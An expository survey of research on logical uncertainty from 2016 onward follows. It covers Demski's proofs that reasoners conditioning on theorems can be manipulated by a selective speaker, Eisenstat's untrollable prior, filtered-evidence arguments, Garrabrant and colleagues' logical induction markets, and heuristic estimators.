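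## Updating on proofs that someone else selects, 2016 to 2020

Someone who has checked a proof, or run a program that checks it, can accept the theorem without trusting its author. They can then condition on the theorem as they would on an observation, which Pettigrew recommends for any statement in which a person already had a credence. In 2016 Abram Demski studied a reasoner who does this with every theorem they encounter. Such a reasoner is trollable, meaning that a speaker who presents only true theorems with correct proofs can make the reasoner nearly certain that an unsettled conjecture is true, then nearly certain that it is false, and can keep switching them back and forth for as long as the conjecture stays unsettled.

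### The case for conditioning on proofs

Theories of logical uncertainty had tended to include two ways of updating. The reasoner conditioned on observations but used some other procedure to adjust its credences when it found a proof. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* calls this mismatch potentially concerning.

Suppose that on Monday a mathematician has credence 0.8 in a conjecture on the assumption that somebody proves a certain lemma by Tuesday, but her procedure for updating on proofs would give her a credence of only 0.6. On Monday she thinks that if the lemma is proved, she should pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the conjecture is true. But if she sees a proof on Tuesday, she will refuse the bet. She would therefore replace the procedure on Monday if she could. If she instead conditions on the proof, her Tuesday credence will be the 0.8 she already thought right, so she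 has no reason to replace her procedure.

Demski wanted to condition on proofs in a way that the earlier self would endorse. Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) develops this idea from a puzzle by Vladimir Slepnev. A nearly infallible predictor commits to a plan and then computes the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, it will ask you for $100. If the digit is 1, it will give you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the other case. Someone who thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely expects to gain $4,950 on average by being someone who would pay. Someone who has worked out that the digit is 0, and considers only possibilities consistent with that, refuses. So someone who hasn't done the calculation has a reason to avoid calculating the digit and then acting on the answer.

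Demski responded by judging plans by the credences the agent held while still ignorant, which gave some weight to impossible worlds. Where no predictor is involved, the plan that looked best before a proof should still look best afterwards, and conditioning seemed to be the way to ensure this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) listed the proposal among its new research posts on March 5 of that year.

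The updates are "naturalistic" in that the source of a proof makes no difference. If the reasoner knows that another computer uses the same logic as its own theorem-prover, the other computer's results should count as much as the theorem-prover's. In some earlier theories they didn't, a problem Paul Christiano had called the paradox of ignorance. If Demski's proposal had worked, it would have come close to making proofs shareable the way observations are.

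For the same reason, the reasoner conditions on "x is provable" rather than on x. Another machine can report that a proof exists, and the earlier self needn't assume that its later self's beliefs are true. The prior then has to guarantee that anything provable is true, so that learning of a proof makes x certain. Demski built such a prior by imagining someone who draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The test for consistency uses a logic of provability simple enough for a computer to check. The credence in x is the chance that x is kept. Demski had not shown that these credences would converge as the reasoner learned more theorems.

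### A prior made of coin tosses

*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* gives the simplest example of what can go wrong. Suppose a reasoner gives every sentence a credence of 0.5, independently of every other sentence, so the four combinations of truth values for two sentences x and y are equally likely. Then someone proves that x implies y.

| x | y | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
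| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The credence in x falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so its odds have halved. The credence in y rises to 2/3, so its odds have doubled.

A speaker can repeat this with any sentence that hasn't come up yet. For any z, x trivially implies "x or z", and proving this for a new z halves the odds of x. The odds double each time the reasoner instead proves that "x and z" implies x, which is just as trivial. If nobody ever proves or refutes x, the reasoner's probability for x can end up close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which of these trivial implications it proves first.

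This reasoner is foolish because it treats "x or z" as unrelated to x. We can fix that by requiring propositional coherence, which means that the credences respect everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The speaker then can't use such trivialities, but a less obvious trick still works.

### Why every computable prior has this weakness

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) includes a short proof, mainly by Scott Garrabrant, that covers every propositionally coherent prior a computer could use. It relies on a limit to what programs can do with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The axioms prove some sentences, called theorems, and refute others by proving their negations. They neither prove nor refute the rest. No program can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence, even if it may give any answer to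 the remaining sentences.

Suppose there were such a program. We can use a method of Kurt Gödel's to write a sentence D that is true exactly when the program outputs no on D. If the program outputs yes, D is false, and we can refute it from the axioms by retracing the program's steps, so the output should have been no. If the program outputs no, D is true, and we can prove it from the axioms in the same way, so the output should have been yes.

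Now take a reasoner whose prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and any sentence x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Because the prior is computable, we can write a program that works out P(y given x) for any sentence y, then answers yes if the result is above 1/2 and no otherwise.
2. Suppose that P(t given x) were above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so it too would be above 1/2, which would put the refutable sentence below 1/2. Our program would then answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence, which is impossible.
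3. So there is some theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2.
4. The speaker finds a proof of t and announces "x implies t". This is also a theorem, since anything implies a theorem. It rules out only the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half the probability of x. The cases where x is false are untouched, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

After the update, the reasoner's credences are still computable and propositionally coherent, so the same argument supplies another theorem for the speaker to announce, and the process can repeat. If each announcement exactly halves the odds, a credence that starts at 0.5 falls to 1/3 after one announcement, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three.

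| Theorems announced | Odds of x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| 5 | 1:32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1:1,024 | just under 0.1% |

The speaker can raise the credence in x by applying the same argument to not-x. For some theorem t, P(t given not-x) is at most 1/2, so announcing "not-x implies t" cuts the odds of not-x by at least half, which at least doubles the odds of x. Twenty such announcements would take the reasoner from the bottom row of the table to more than 99.9% confidence in x. As long as x remains unsettled and the credence hasn't reached 0 or 1, the speaker can switch between raising and lowering it as often as they like.

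Something similar may happen to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom. That seems a reasonable response to one surprising consequence, but it becomes a problem when a speaker looks for consequences that will surprise this particular listener and presents only those.

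The result is consistent with the fact that conditioning on a fixed list of theorems, however long, gives the same credences in any order. The full list of theorems never ends, so the speaker can always present more that push credences one way and postpone those that push them the other way.

The speaker also withholds information by proving t but announcing only the weaker "x implies t". Suppose x and t are independent and each has credence 0.5. The announcement lowers the credence in x to 1/3. Learning t itself would also rule out the case where x and t are both false, which would return the credence in x to 1/2. A reader of Demski's post suggested that the credence in x might stay within some range if a proof of "not-x implies t" always followed a proof of "x implies t", since the two together imply t. A listener who reads the proofs might also notice t, because the easiest way to prove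 "x implies t" is to prove t first. But learning t doesn't protect the listener in general, because the speaker can choose theorems that are more probable if x is false than if it is true.

### Why it doesn't help to condition on provability

Demski's reasoner conditions on "x is provable", but the speaker can still lower its credence in x by a slightly less direct method. Call a sentence irrefutable if the axioms don't prove its negation. The speaker lowers the reasoner's credence that x is irrefutable. Since anything refutable is false, the reasoner's credence in x can't be higher than its credence that x is irrefutable, so it is forced down too.

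We can show this with the same limit on programs. Consider how likely the reasoner thinks it is that "x implies y" is provable, given that x is irrefutable. If "x implies y" and "x implies not-y" were both provable, then x would be refutable. So, given that x is irrefutable, the probabilities of these two cases sum to at most 1. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 on this measure, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, and a program could again tell them apart. Hence some theorem t is at 1/2 or less. The speaker announces that "x implies t" is provable. This was certain if x is refutable, because a refutable sentence provably implies everything, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2 in favor of x being refutable. (Demski's own proof uses a lemma in which one inequality points the wrong way, but this argument reaches the same theorem.)

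The speaker can manipulate slightly fewer sentences in this version. They can drive the credence in x both up and down only if the reasoner thinks that x might be provable and also that it might be refutable. Demski proves that this remains true of some sentences whatever else the reasoner learns, and that the speaker can make the credences in them swing forever between values as close to 0 and 1 as the speaker likes.

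The speaker can use the same trick on sentences that somebody will later prove or refute, and make the reasoner badly wrong about them until then. So the trick is a problem even if beliefs about sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute hardly matter.

### A troll who needs no skill

To find the theorem that will do the most damage, a speaker must know the reasoner's credences and do a lot of computing. So a reasoner with more computing power than the speaker might seem safe. Predicting the speaker's next announcement might also help, since someone who fully expects an announcement hardly changes their mind when it comes.

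*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, which Demski posted on May 20, 2016, rules out both defenses. The speaker goes through all the theorems in some order and announces "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂", "x implies t₃" and so on. In the version without provability, the nth announcement multiplies the odds of x by the probability of tₙ given x and the theorems already used. The product of these factors is the probability, given x, that all the theorems used so far are true.

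If this product stayed above some positive number forever, we could use the prior to generate random verdicts on every sentence, with a positive chance of getting a complete and consistent set that agreed with the axioms. No computable process has such a chance, so the product must approach zero, and so must the credence in x. The individual steps may become tiny. If the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the later announcements barely change the odds of x, but the first 999 together reduce them by a factor of 1,000.

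So a single speaker who follows a simple, predictable procedure defeats every such prior, even one with a powerful method for predicting sequences. The reasoner is safe from a theorem only if it has already found it, and even that doesn't help if it chose what to prove by anticipating the speaker.

Demski's main worry was that a reasoner may mislead itself even without a speaker. A reasoner that looks for proofs in some order of its own is in the same position as one listening to a speaker who presents them in that order.

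### Doubts about the original argument

*Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, posted five days later, presents a dilemma. A reasoner that updates on proofs without conditioning on them will want to replace its own procedure, like the mathematician on Monday. A reasoner that conditions is trollable but doesn't realize it, because it assigns probability zero to the infinite sequence of announcements that would mislead it. Demski considered an extreme way out, in which rational beliefs would no longer have to respect a language as rich as arithmetic, whose consequences never run out. Demski didn't endorse this, and suspected that other formalisms might hide the difficulty instead of solving it.

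By June 18, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski had come to doubt the first half of the dilemma. The argument had treated two kinds of endorsement as one. You can think that your later self will make good plans without having conditional credences today that match your later self's credences for each proof you might see.

Suppose that if the mathematician imagines having credence 0.6 in the conjecture on Tuesday, she thinks 0.6 would be right, and likewise for every other number. She then has no reason to interfere with Tuesday's plans. But she may not know which credence a given proof will lead to, because working it out could take more calculation than she can do on Monday. The two kinds of endorsement coincide only if she knows exactly how she will react to each proof. She did know this in the 0.8 and 0.6 example, which is why she wanted to override her later self.

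This seems right, and it removes most of the reason to condition on proofs. People trust a calculator without having a conditional credence for every answer it might display. That September, Garrabrant and colleagues published a method that resists trolling and doesn't work by conditioning. It remained unclear whether someone who did update by conditioning had to be trollable.

### Conditioning on the announcement

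A remark in a discussion at MIRI suggested a possible source of the mistake. If someone shows you balls from a ball pit, what you should conclude about the colors in the pit depends on how they choose the balls. The reasoner had been conditioning on theorems without accounting for the fact that someone had chosen them.

The Monty Hall problem is a familiar example of this mistake. A prize is behind one of three doors, A, B or C, and a contestant picks A. The host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door other than A, choosing at random if both B and C are empty. He opens C. If the contestant conditions only on the fact that the prize isn't behind C, A and B each get probability 1/2. But the host had a 1/2 chance of opening C if the prize is behind A, and was certain to open it if the prize is behind B. Conditioning on the host's opening C gives the correct probabilities, 1/3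 for A and 2/3 for B.

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that does the equivalent for theorems, and Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented it in January 2018. The reasoner imagines a speaker who endlessly draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. If a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone, the speaker discards it and draws again. The credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the resulting sequence. When somebody proves a theorem s, the reasoner conditions on the statement that s was the next sentence in the sequence, not just on s.

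The construction is close to one Demski had already used, but the sequence now represents what the reasoner hears, in the order it hears it.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each draw has a 0.1 chance of being x and a 0.1 chance of being not-x. Each of 40 unrelated sentences and each of their negations has a 0.01 chance, and the implications the speaker announces have negligible weight. x starts with credence 0.5 because x and not-x are equally likely to be drawn first.

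Now somebody proves that x implies t, where t is one of the 40. Four draws matter. Drawing x makes x true, while drawing not-x or not-t makes it false. Drawing t leaves the question where it was before the announcement, with even chances. So the credence in x becomes

(0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.105 / 0.22, or about 0.48.

The next table compares this with a reasoner who has the same initial credences but conditions only on the theorem.

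| Implications announced | Credence in x, conditioning on the theorems | Credence in x, conditioning on the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.25 |

With Eisenstat's prior, the credence in x can't fall below 0.1 unless something already announced contradicts x. No matter how many implications have accumulated, x may still be the next sentence drawn, and its consequences would then follow. In general, if a draw has probability m of being x, the credence in x is at least m while the question is open, and at most 1 minus the probability of drawing not-x.

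### Why the limit doesn't depend on the order

Demski's post also shows that the credence settles down, which a minimum and a maximum alone wouldn't guarantee, since it could still swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Suppose nobody ever proves or refutes x. Choose a finite collection of sentences, including x and not-x, that accounts for 99.9% of the probability on each draw. With the numbers above, the chance of drawing a sentence outside this collection before x or not-x is at most 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%.

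A finite collection of sentences has finitely many combinations of truth values, so after a finite time the speaker's theorems will have ruled out all the combinations they ever will. From then on, a new theorem can affect x only through sentences outside the collection, and those are very unlikely to come up in time to matter. We can make the remaining movement as small as we like by choosing a larger collection.

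The limit depends on which combinations the theorems eventually rule out, not on the order in which they arrive. So two people who start with the same prior and hear the same theorems will approach the same credence in x, even if one of them listens to a troll. If the announcements eventually include every logical truth, the limit is also fully coherent. Hearing a theorem again changes nothing, because it rules out no further sequences of draws.

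The troll can still manipulate the person's beliefs before the limit. The probabilities of all possible draws sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a 1% chance or more of coming up next. For almost every sentence, the guaranteed minimum probability is tiny. A minimum of one in a billion won't stop a troll from making someone 99.9% confident that a true conjecture is false. But the troll can't keep reversing the person's opinion by large amounts forever.

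The reasoner also has to check whether long lists of sentences are consistent in propositional logic, and the known methods can take exponential time.

### What the untrollable reasoner can't learn

Eisenstat's reasoner is stable, but in exchange it learns few patterns. It always treats the next sentence as a random draw from the same fixed distribution. Even after a speaker has produced a thousand theorems in a row that count against x, it doesn't infer that the speaker is choosing them. This model of the speaker is mistaken, but it gives the reasoner the right kind of protection.

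Eisenstat's prior also generalizes poorly about mathematics. A mathematician who has seen proofs that each of the first thousand numbers has some property would normally become more confident that the next one has it. Under this prior, the proofs hardly matter unless someone also announces sentences that connect the cases. A reasoner with this prior who finds a calculator's first thousand answers correct has the same trouble learning to trust the next one. This is a serious fault in a theory of sharing, since listeners often rely on sources whose results they can't check one by one.

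In February 2018, Appel tried to remove this limitation in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* by adding a pool of randomly chosen programs. Each program reads the sentences so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next one. For example, a program might reject any list in which a certain calculator outputs a false sentence. A program leaves the pool if it takes too long to answer or rejects a sentence the speaker actually announces. The remaining programs influence what the reasoner expects next, so the reasoner comes to trust a calculator with a good record.

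Appel's programs judge proposed sentences, whereas an earlier prior of Demski's used programs that list sentences. There is no general way to tell whether a program that produces an endless list will ever produce x, so a reasoner that gave such a program much weight couldn't set a limit in advance on the time needed to calculate its credence in x.

But Appel soon found problems with the new scheme. A program may agree with the past for a long time and then reject both x and not-x, which removes it from the pool. The reasoner can therefore become nearly certain that a rule that has always held will someday fail. It also can't easily represent the possibility that neither x nor not-x will come up for an extremely long time. Appel presented the scheme as unfinished and argued for several of its good properties only informally.

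### Trusting a speaker who chooses what to say

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. With observations, the standard remedy is to account for the selection, as with the reporter who announced only positive tests. Doing so can even reverse which hypothesis the evidence favors. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives the example of a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. He can't lie, but he can leave out things he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds.

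Suppose a box can have any of ten marks, each of which appears on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones, independently of the others. The salesman mentions four. If we condition only on those four, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5 in favor of a diamond. But if we know he would have mentioned every mark he saw, the other six must be missing, and each missing mark has a ratio of 2/3. The combined ratio is about 0.44, so his speech is evidence that the box is empty.

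In March 2020, Demski argued that a listener can't fully apply this remedy to a speaker who announces theorems. Demski called the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because the argument was informal. It says that nobody who conditions on a speaker's remarks can meet all of these conditions:

- **Rich hypotheses:** the listener gives some probability to the speaker following any program that lists statements.
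- **Trust:** the listener believes that the speaker is honest, so that anything the speaker will ever say is true.
- **Minimal consistency:** the listener knows that a statement and its negation can't both be true.
- **Computability:** a program can calculate the listener's credences at every stage.

Suppose the speaker follows a simple program that eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. A listener whose hypotheses are rich enough to include this program gives its exact sequence of announcements some prior probability, say 1/1,000. Every other sequence differs from it somewhere, so as the speaker talks, the total prior probability of the other sequences that still fit shrinks towards zero. Once that total falls below 1/1,000, the listener is more than 50% confident in the correct sequence.

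At that moment the listener must be more than 50% confident, for each theorem, that the speaker will eventually announce it, even if that takes a billion years. Since the listener trusts the speaker, the listener's credence in every theorem must already be above 1/2. Minimal consistency then requires a credence below 1/2 in every refutable sentence. If the credences were computable, a program could use them to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

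The difficulty in this argument comes from everything the speaker will eventually say. The speaker is simple, and the listener may be able to predict the next remark easily. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the difficulty by giving up rich hypotheses. In the discussion that followed, Demski agreed that the best reading of the result is that nobody can extend Eisenstat's prior to learn all such patterns.

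### Objections to the 2020 argument

One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be sure that the speaker was listing the theorems of arithmetic, yet be wrong about which statements are theorems. For example, the listener might think it 99% likely that the speaker would deny some particular theorem. Demski replied that the hypothesis is a particular program that announces that theorem at a definite step, not the vague idea that the speaker lists theorems. Anyone who gives the program a probability above 1/2 must give each of its outputs at least that probability.

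The commenter then suggested that the problem came from requiring the listener to reason now about all the outputs of an endless process, and had little to do with honesty. Demski largely agreed but thought that this requirement was part of the ordinary theory of conditioning, which has no way to express that a hypothesis implies something the listener hasn't worked out yet. That makes the result a version of the problem of logical omniscience, because an attempt to avoid assuming omniscience about mathematics ended up assuming omniscience about what a speaker will say.

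Another commenter objected to the trust condition because it covers everything the speaker will ever say. Suppose Alice has to answer Bob's yes-or-no questions, and Carol sometimes tells her a question and its answer. Alice may be unable to use the assumption that Carol will never say anything false. But she might be able to use a weaker one, that Carol's answer to Bob's question is correct if Carol has already given it or will give it within the next thousand steps. The commenter proposed that Alice could learn this as an incomplete hypothesis, one that makes predictions about only some things. She would then answer correctly whenever the weaker assumption covered the question.

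This is a sensible way to use a reliable source, much as people use reference books. Demski objected that Alice still couldn't entertain the idea that Carol is perfectly honest, which seems a simple thing to suspect about someone. It would be more satisfying if she could hold that belief and use approximations to work with it. The commenter answered that perfect honesty isn't hard to learn by itself, since Alice need only repeat answers she has already heard. Learning to predict Carol isn't necessarily hard either. But the two together imply an answer to every question Carol will ever address, and Alice may not be able to work out those answers.

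A later essay claimed that people face the same impossibility when they follow the news through outlets from two political camps, each reporting selected facts with unknown reliability. Readers weren't convinced. One asked for a mathematical definition of the problem and a proof. Another pointed out that anyone can check an outlet's coverage against the text of a new law or a court's ruling.

With theorems, a listener can make only part of the corresponding check. Someone who hears that x implies t can verify the proof, and may be able to find out whether t is true on its own. But they can't correct for what the speaker left out the way we did with the salesman's six missing marks, because there are infinitely many theorems, compared with ten places to look in the salesman's box, and no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem.

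## Combining many pieces of reasoning in one estimate, 2016 to 2026

A listener who can't tell which theorems a speaker has left out can still track whose predictions come true. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues built a theory of logical uncertainty on this idea. Their reasoner, called a logical inductor, runs a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical sentences, and it uses the market's prices as its credences. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents this as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

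### A market with two traders

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1 and bet on a series of mathematical statements. For each statement, they can buy shares that pay $1 if it is true and shares that pay $1 if it is false. Each splits all their money between the two in proportion to their credences. Alice has credence 0.9 in the next statement, so she bets 90 cents that it is true and 10 cents that it is false. Bob has credence 0.5, so he bets 50 cents each way. Together they have bet $1.40 of their $2 that the statement is true, so a share that pays if it is true costs 70 cents.

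Then somebody proves the statement. Alice's 90 cents bought about 1.29 shares, so she now has $1.29, or 64% of the wealth, and Bob has 71 cents. If their credences in the next statement are again 0.9 and 0.5, its price will be 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

| Statements proved in a row | Alice's share of the wealth | Price of the next statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.76 |
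| 2 | 76% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.90 |

If somebody had refuted the first statement instead, Alice would have had 33 cents left, and the next price would have been about 0.57.

Wealth in this market follows Bayes' rule. Each proof multiplies the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which is the likelihood ratio for someone deciding which of them to trust. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock designed a learning algorithm around a similar market in 2012.

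The price can't rise above 0.9, no matter how many statements turn out to be true, because no trader bets at a higher probability. This limits the damage from copying. If a third trader with $1 copies Alice, the opening price rises from 0.70 to 0.77, but it can't pass 0.9. But two traders with independent reasons for a credence of 0.9 can't push the price past 0.9 either, although together their reasons might justify 0.99. To reach 0.99, the market needs another trader who has noticed that statements they both favor are almost always true.

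### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues' market has a share for every sentence in a formal language. Each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Each day, a deductive process releases more theorems. For example, on day n it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.

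A trader is a program that reads all the prices so far, including today's, and issues orders to buy and sell. It must choose its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It doesn't need to assign a probability to anything. For example, a trader might only compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. This makes money whenever the prices differ, whatever the sentence is about.

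At any time, many of the sentences a trader has bet on are still undecided, so its holdings have a range of possible values. Garrabrant and colleagues value the holdings under every combination of truth values consistent with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it.

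Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process released a proof of it on day 10. A trader that bought one share a day would have risked $5 by then. By day 1,000 it would have paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit would keep growing, so this market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose it buys ten shares in x at 20 cents each and ten in y at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If somebody proves "x or y", the holdings are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which is true.

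In the usual betting argument for coherence, the bookmaker may know all of logic. Under the new criterion, bookmakers count only if they have limited computing power and could win an unlimited amount over time while risking a limited one.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues described a program and proved that it meets this criterion. The program sets the prices for each day n in four steps.

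1. It goes through a list of all possible traders and admits the first n.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than that.
3. It combines the traders into one trading firm. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and the firm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

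The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and its losses from all the others are limited. Since the firm can't exploit the market, no trader can.

The fourth step works only if each trader's orders change gradually as prices change. The sentence "On day n, this sentence costs less than 50 cents" shows why. If traders could buy it whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, they would buy or sell at every price, and no price would balance the market. If their buying gradually tapers off and turns into selling as the price rises, they do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the traded sentences at once.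 The price of a sentence like the one above approaches 50 cents as n grows.

In Alice and Bob's much simpler market, the price was the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, and they settled every bet before making the next one. In the full construction, a trader may detect only one kind of inconsistency, its bets may never settle, and the price is set so that the firm can gain almost nothing. New traders also join every day, and every pattern that a fast program can find will eventually have a trader that bets on it.

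### What the market guarantees

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time at limited risk. So nobody can drive a logical inductor's credence back and forth forever, as a troll can with a reasoner that conditions on theorems. However, the proof doesn't show that the price would settle at the same level if the theorems arrived in another order, whereas Eisenstat's prior ensures this. The prices also become coherent in the limit, with theorems approaching 1, refutable sentences approaching 0, and the rest obeying the probability axioms.

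A logical inductor can learn to trust a reliable source's claims before they are proved. Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem a day, but the proofs take 1 day, then 10, then 100 and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Eisenstat's reasoner hardly learns from such a track record.

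The prices also become calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if many sentences depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. If nobody can predict the digits, each sentence should cost 50 cents. But when a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, almost all the sentences so far are true, and a price of 50 cents looks badly wrong. In such cases, the market's average error is guaranteed to return close to zero repeatedly, but it may not stay there. The error does shrink to zero over any selection of sentences spaced widely enough for traders to learn whether each one is true before pricing the next.

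These results suggest how a market can distinguish copies from independent sources. Suppose two fast methods for answering yes-or-no questions in mathematics are each right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and half the answers are yes. If their errors are independent, the answer is yes in about 98.8% of the cases where both say yes. If one copies the other, the figure is 90%. In either case, the average price of the sentences that both methods favor will approach the correct figure, because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference. This doesn't require information about where the methods came from, but it may require a very long record.

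A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it has worked out which are true. If exactly three of the sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will come to total about 3, even while nobody can tell which three to favor. Today's price for a sentence also approaches the inductor's expected value for its later price. Probabilities updated on observations follow the same rule, but here the price may change through further reasoning alone.

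Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence y gives another logical inductor, for a deductive process that includes y. To condition on y, we divide the price of "x and y" by the price of y for every sentence x. The resulting probabilities may be nonsense on any particular day. Before the prices reflect how "and" works, "x and y" might cost 12 cents and y only 1 cent, which would give x a probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such figures at 100%.

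### How long the guarantees take

Convergence and full coherence hold only in the limit. The other guarantees are that errors shrink as the days pass, with no bound on how long they take to become small. If we set all of a logical inductor's credences to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because changes on a finite number of days don't affect whether it meets the criterion.

The construction limits each trader's winnings at every moment, but the limit is very high. According to the proof, trader number k with a budget of b dollars can win up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the 20th trader with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million. If this trader makes ten cents on each mispriced sentence, the proof allows for about 63 million mispriced sentences.

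No program can work out in advance how long a logical inductor will take to recognize a theorem. Suppose a program could tell us, for any theorem and any level below 1, the day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. We could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by looking for a proof while checking its price against those days. If the sentence weren't a theorem, its price would settle below 1, so it would eventually be below some level after the day given for that level. But for a theory as strong as arithmetic, no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

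### Why a logical inductor doesn't simply condition on theorems

When a reasoner conditions on a new theorem, it only rescales the weights of the combinations of truth values that are still possible. A logical inductor instead calculates new prices from the traders' orders.

Suppose a troll makes a series of announcements, and a reasoner who conditions on them would halve the odds of x after each one. In the market, the announcements don't determine how far the price of x falls. If prices have previously fallen after such announcements and then recovered, traders who buy after each fall will have grown richer, and their orders will hold the price up next time.

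Garrabrant and colleagues give another reason, based on the universal semimeasure, a prior that combines all computable ways of generating a sequence and favors those with short programs. A reasoner could naturally use this prior for the truth values of arithmetical sentences and condition it on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day, but the prior probability that all the axioms so far are true approaches zero. The argument is much the same as the one Demski used to show that predicting a troll doesn't help. The reasoner therefore divides by ever smaller numbers, and the results may be unreliable.

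A logical inductor's limiting credences give the axioms, taken together, a positive probability. No program can compute these limits, but a program can produce estimates that approach them.

### What the theory leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To find each day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another until one works, checking each against every combination of truth values for the traded sentences. Each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations. Users also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, so a person who needs an answer about one bridge by Friday would have to wait while it set prices for everything else.

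The theory also doesn't measure how much evidence a theorem provides. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper with Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes, which tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They ask how much evidence Zhang's theorem provides, but their criterion doesn't determine an answer. One logical inductor might double its credence on the day of the announcement, while another might not respond to the theorem for a year. Both would meet the criterion as long as they behaved well afterwards.

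Garrabrant and colleagues describe a single inductor that learns from a single deductive process, and don't explain how two inductors should exchange results. If Alice's inductor finds a proof, she can send it to Bob, who can add the theorem to those his inductor receives. Their inductors will also eventually agree about every sentence that the axioms settle, since both prices approach 1 if it is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. It is less clear what Bob should do if Alice sends him only a price of 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor comes to trust its own later prices, which reflect everything it knew before and more. But Alice's inductor may have seen different theorems from Bob's, or relied on the same ones, so he can't treat her price as one his own inductor would reach later.

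### Estimates that take arguments as input

In a market, a new argument has little effect until traders who use arguments of that kind have made money. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, wanted an argument to count as soon as someone presents it. They proposed a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. As with a proof checker, other people have to supply the arguments, but the estimator always gives an answer, even without a complete proof.

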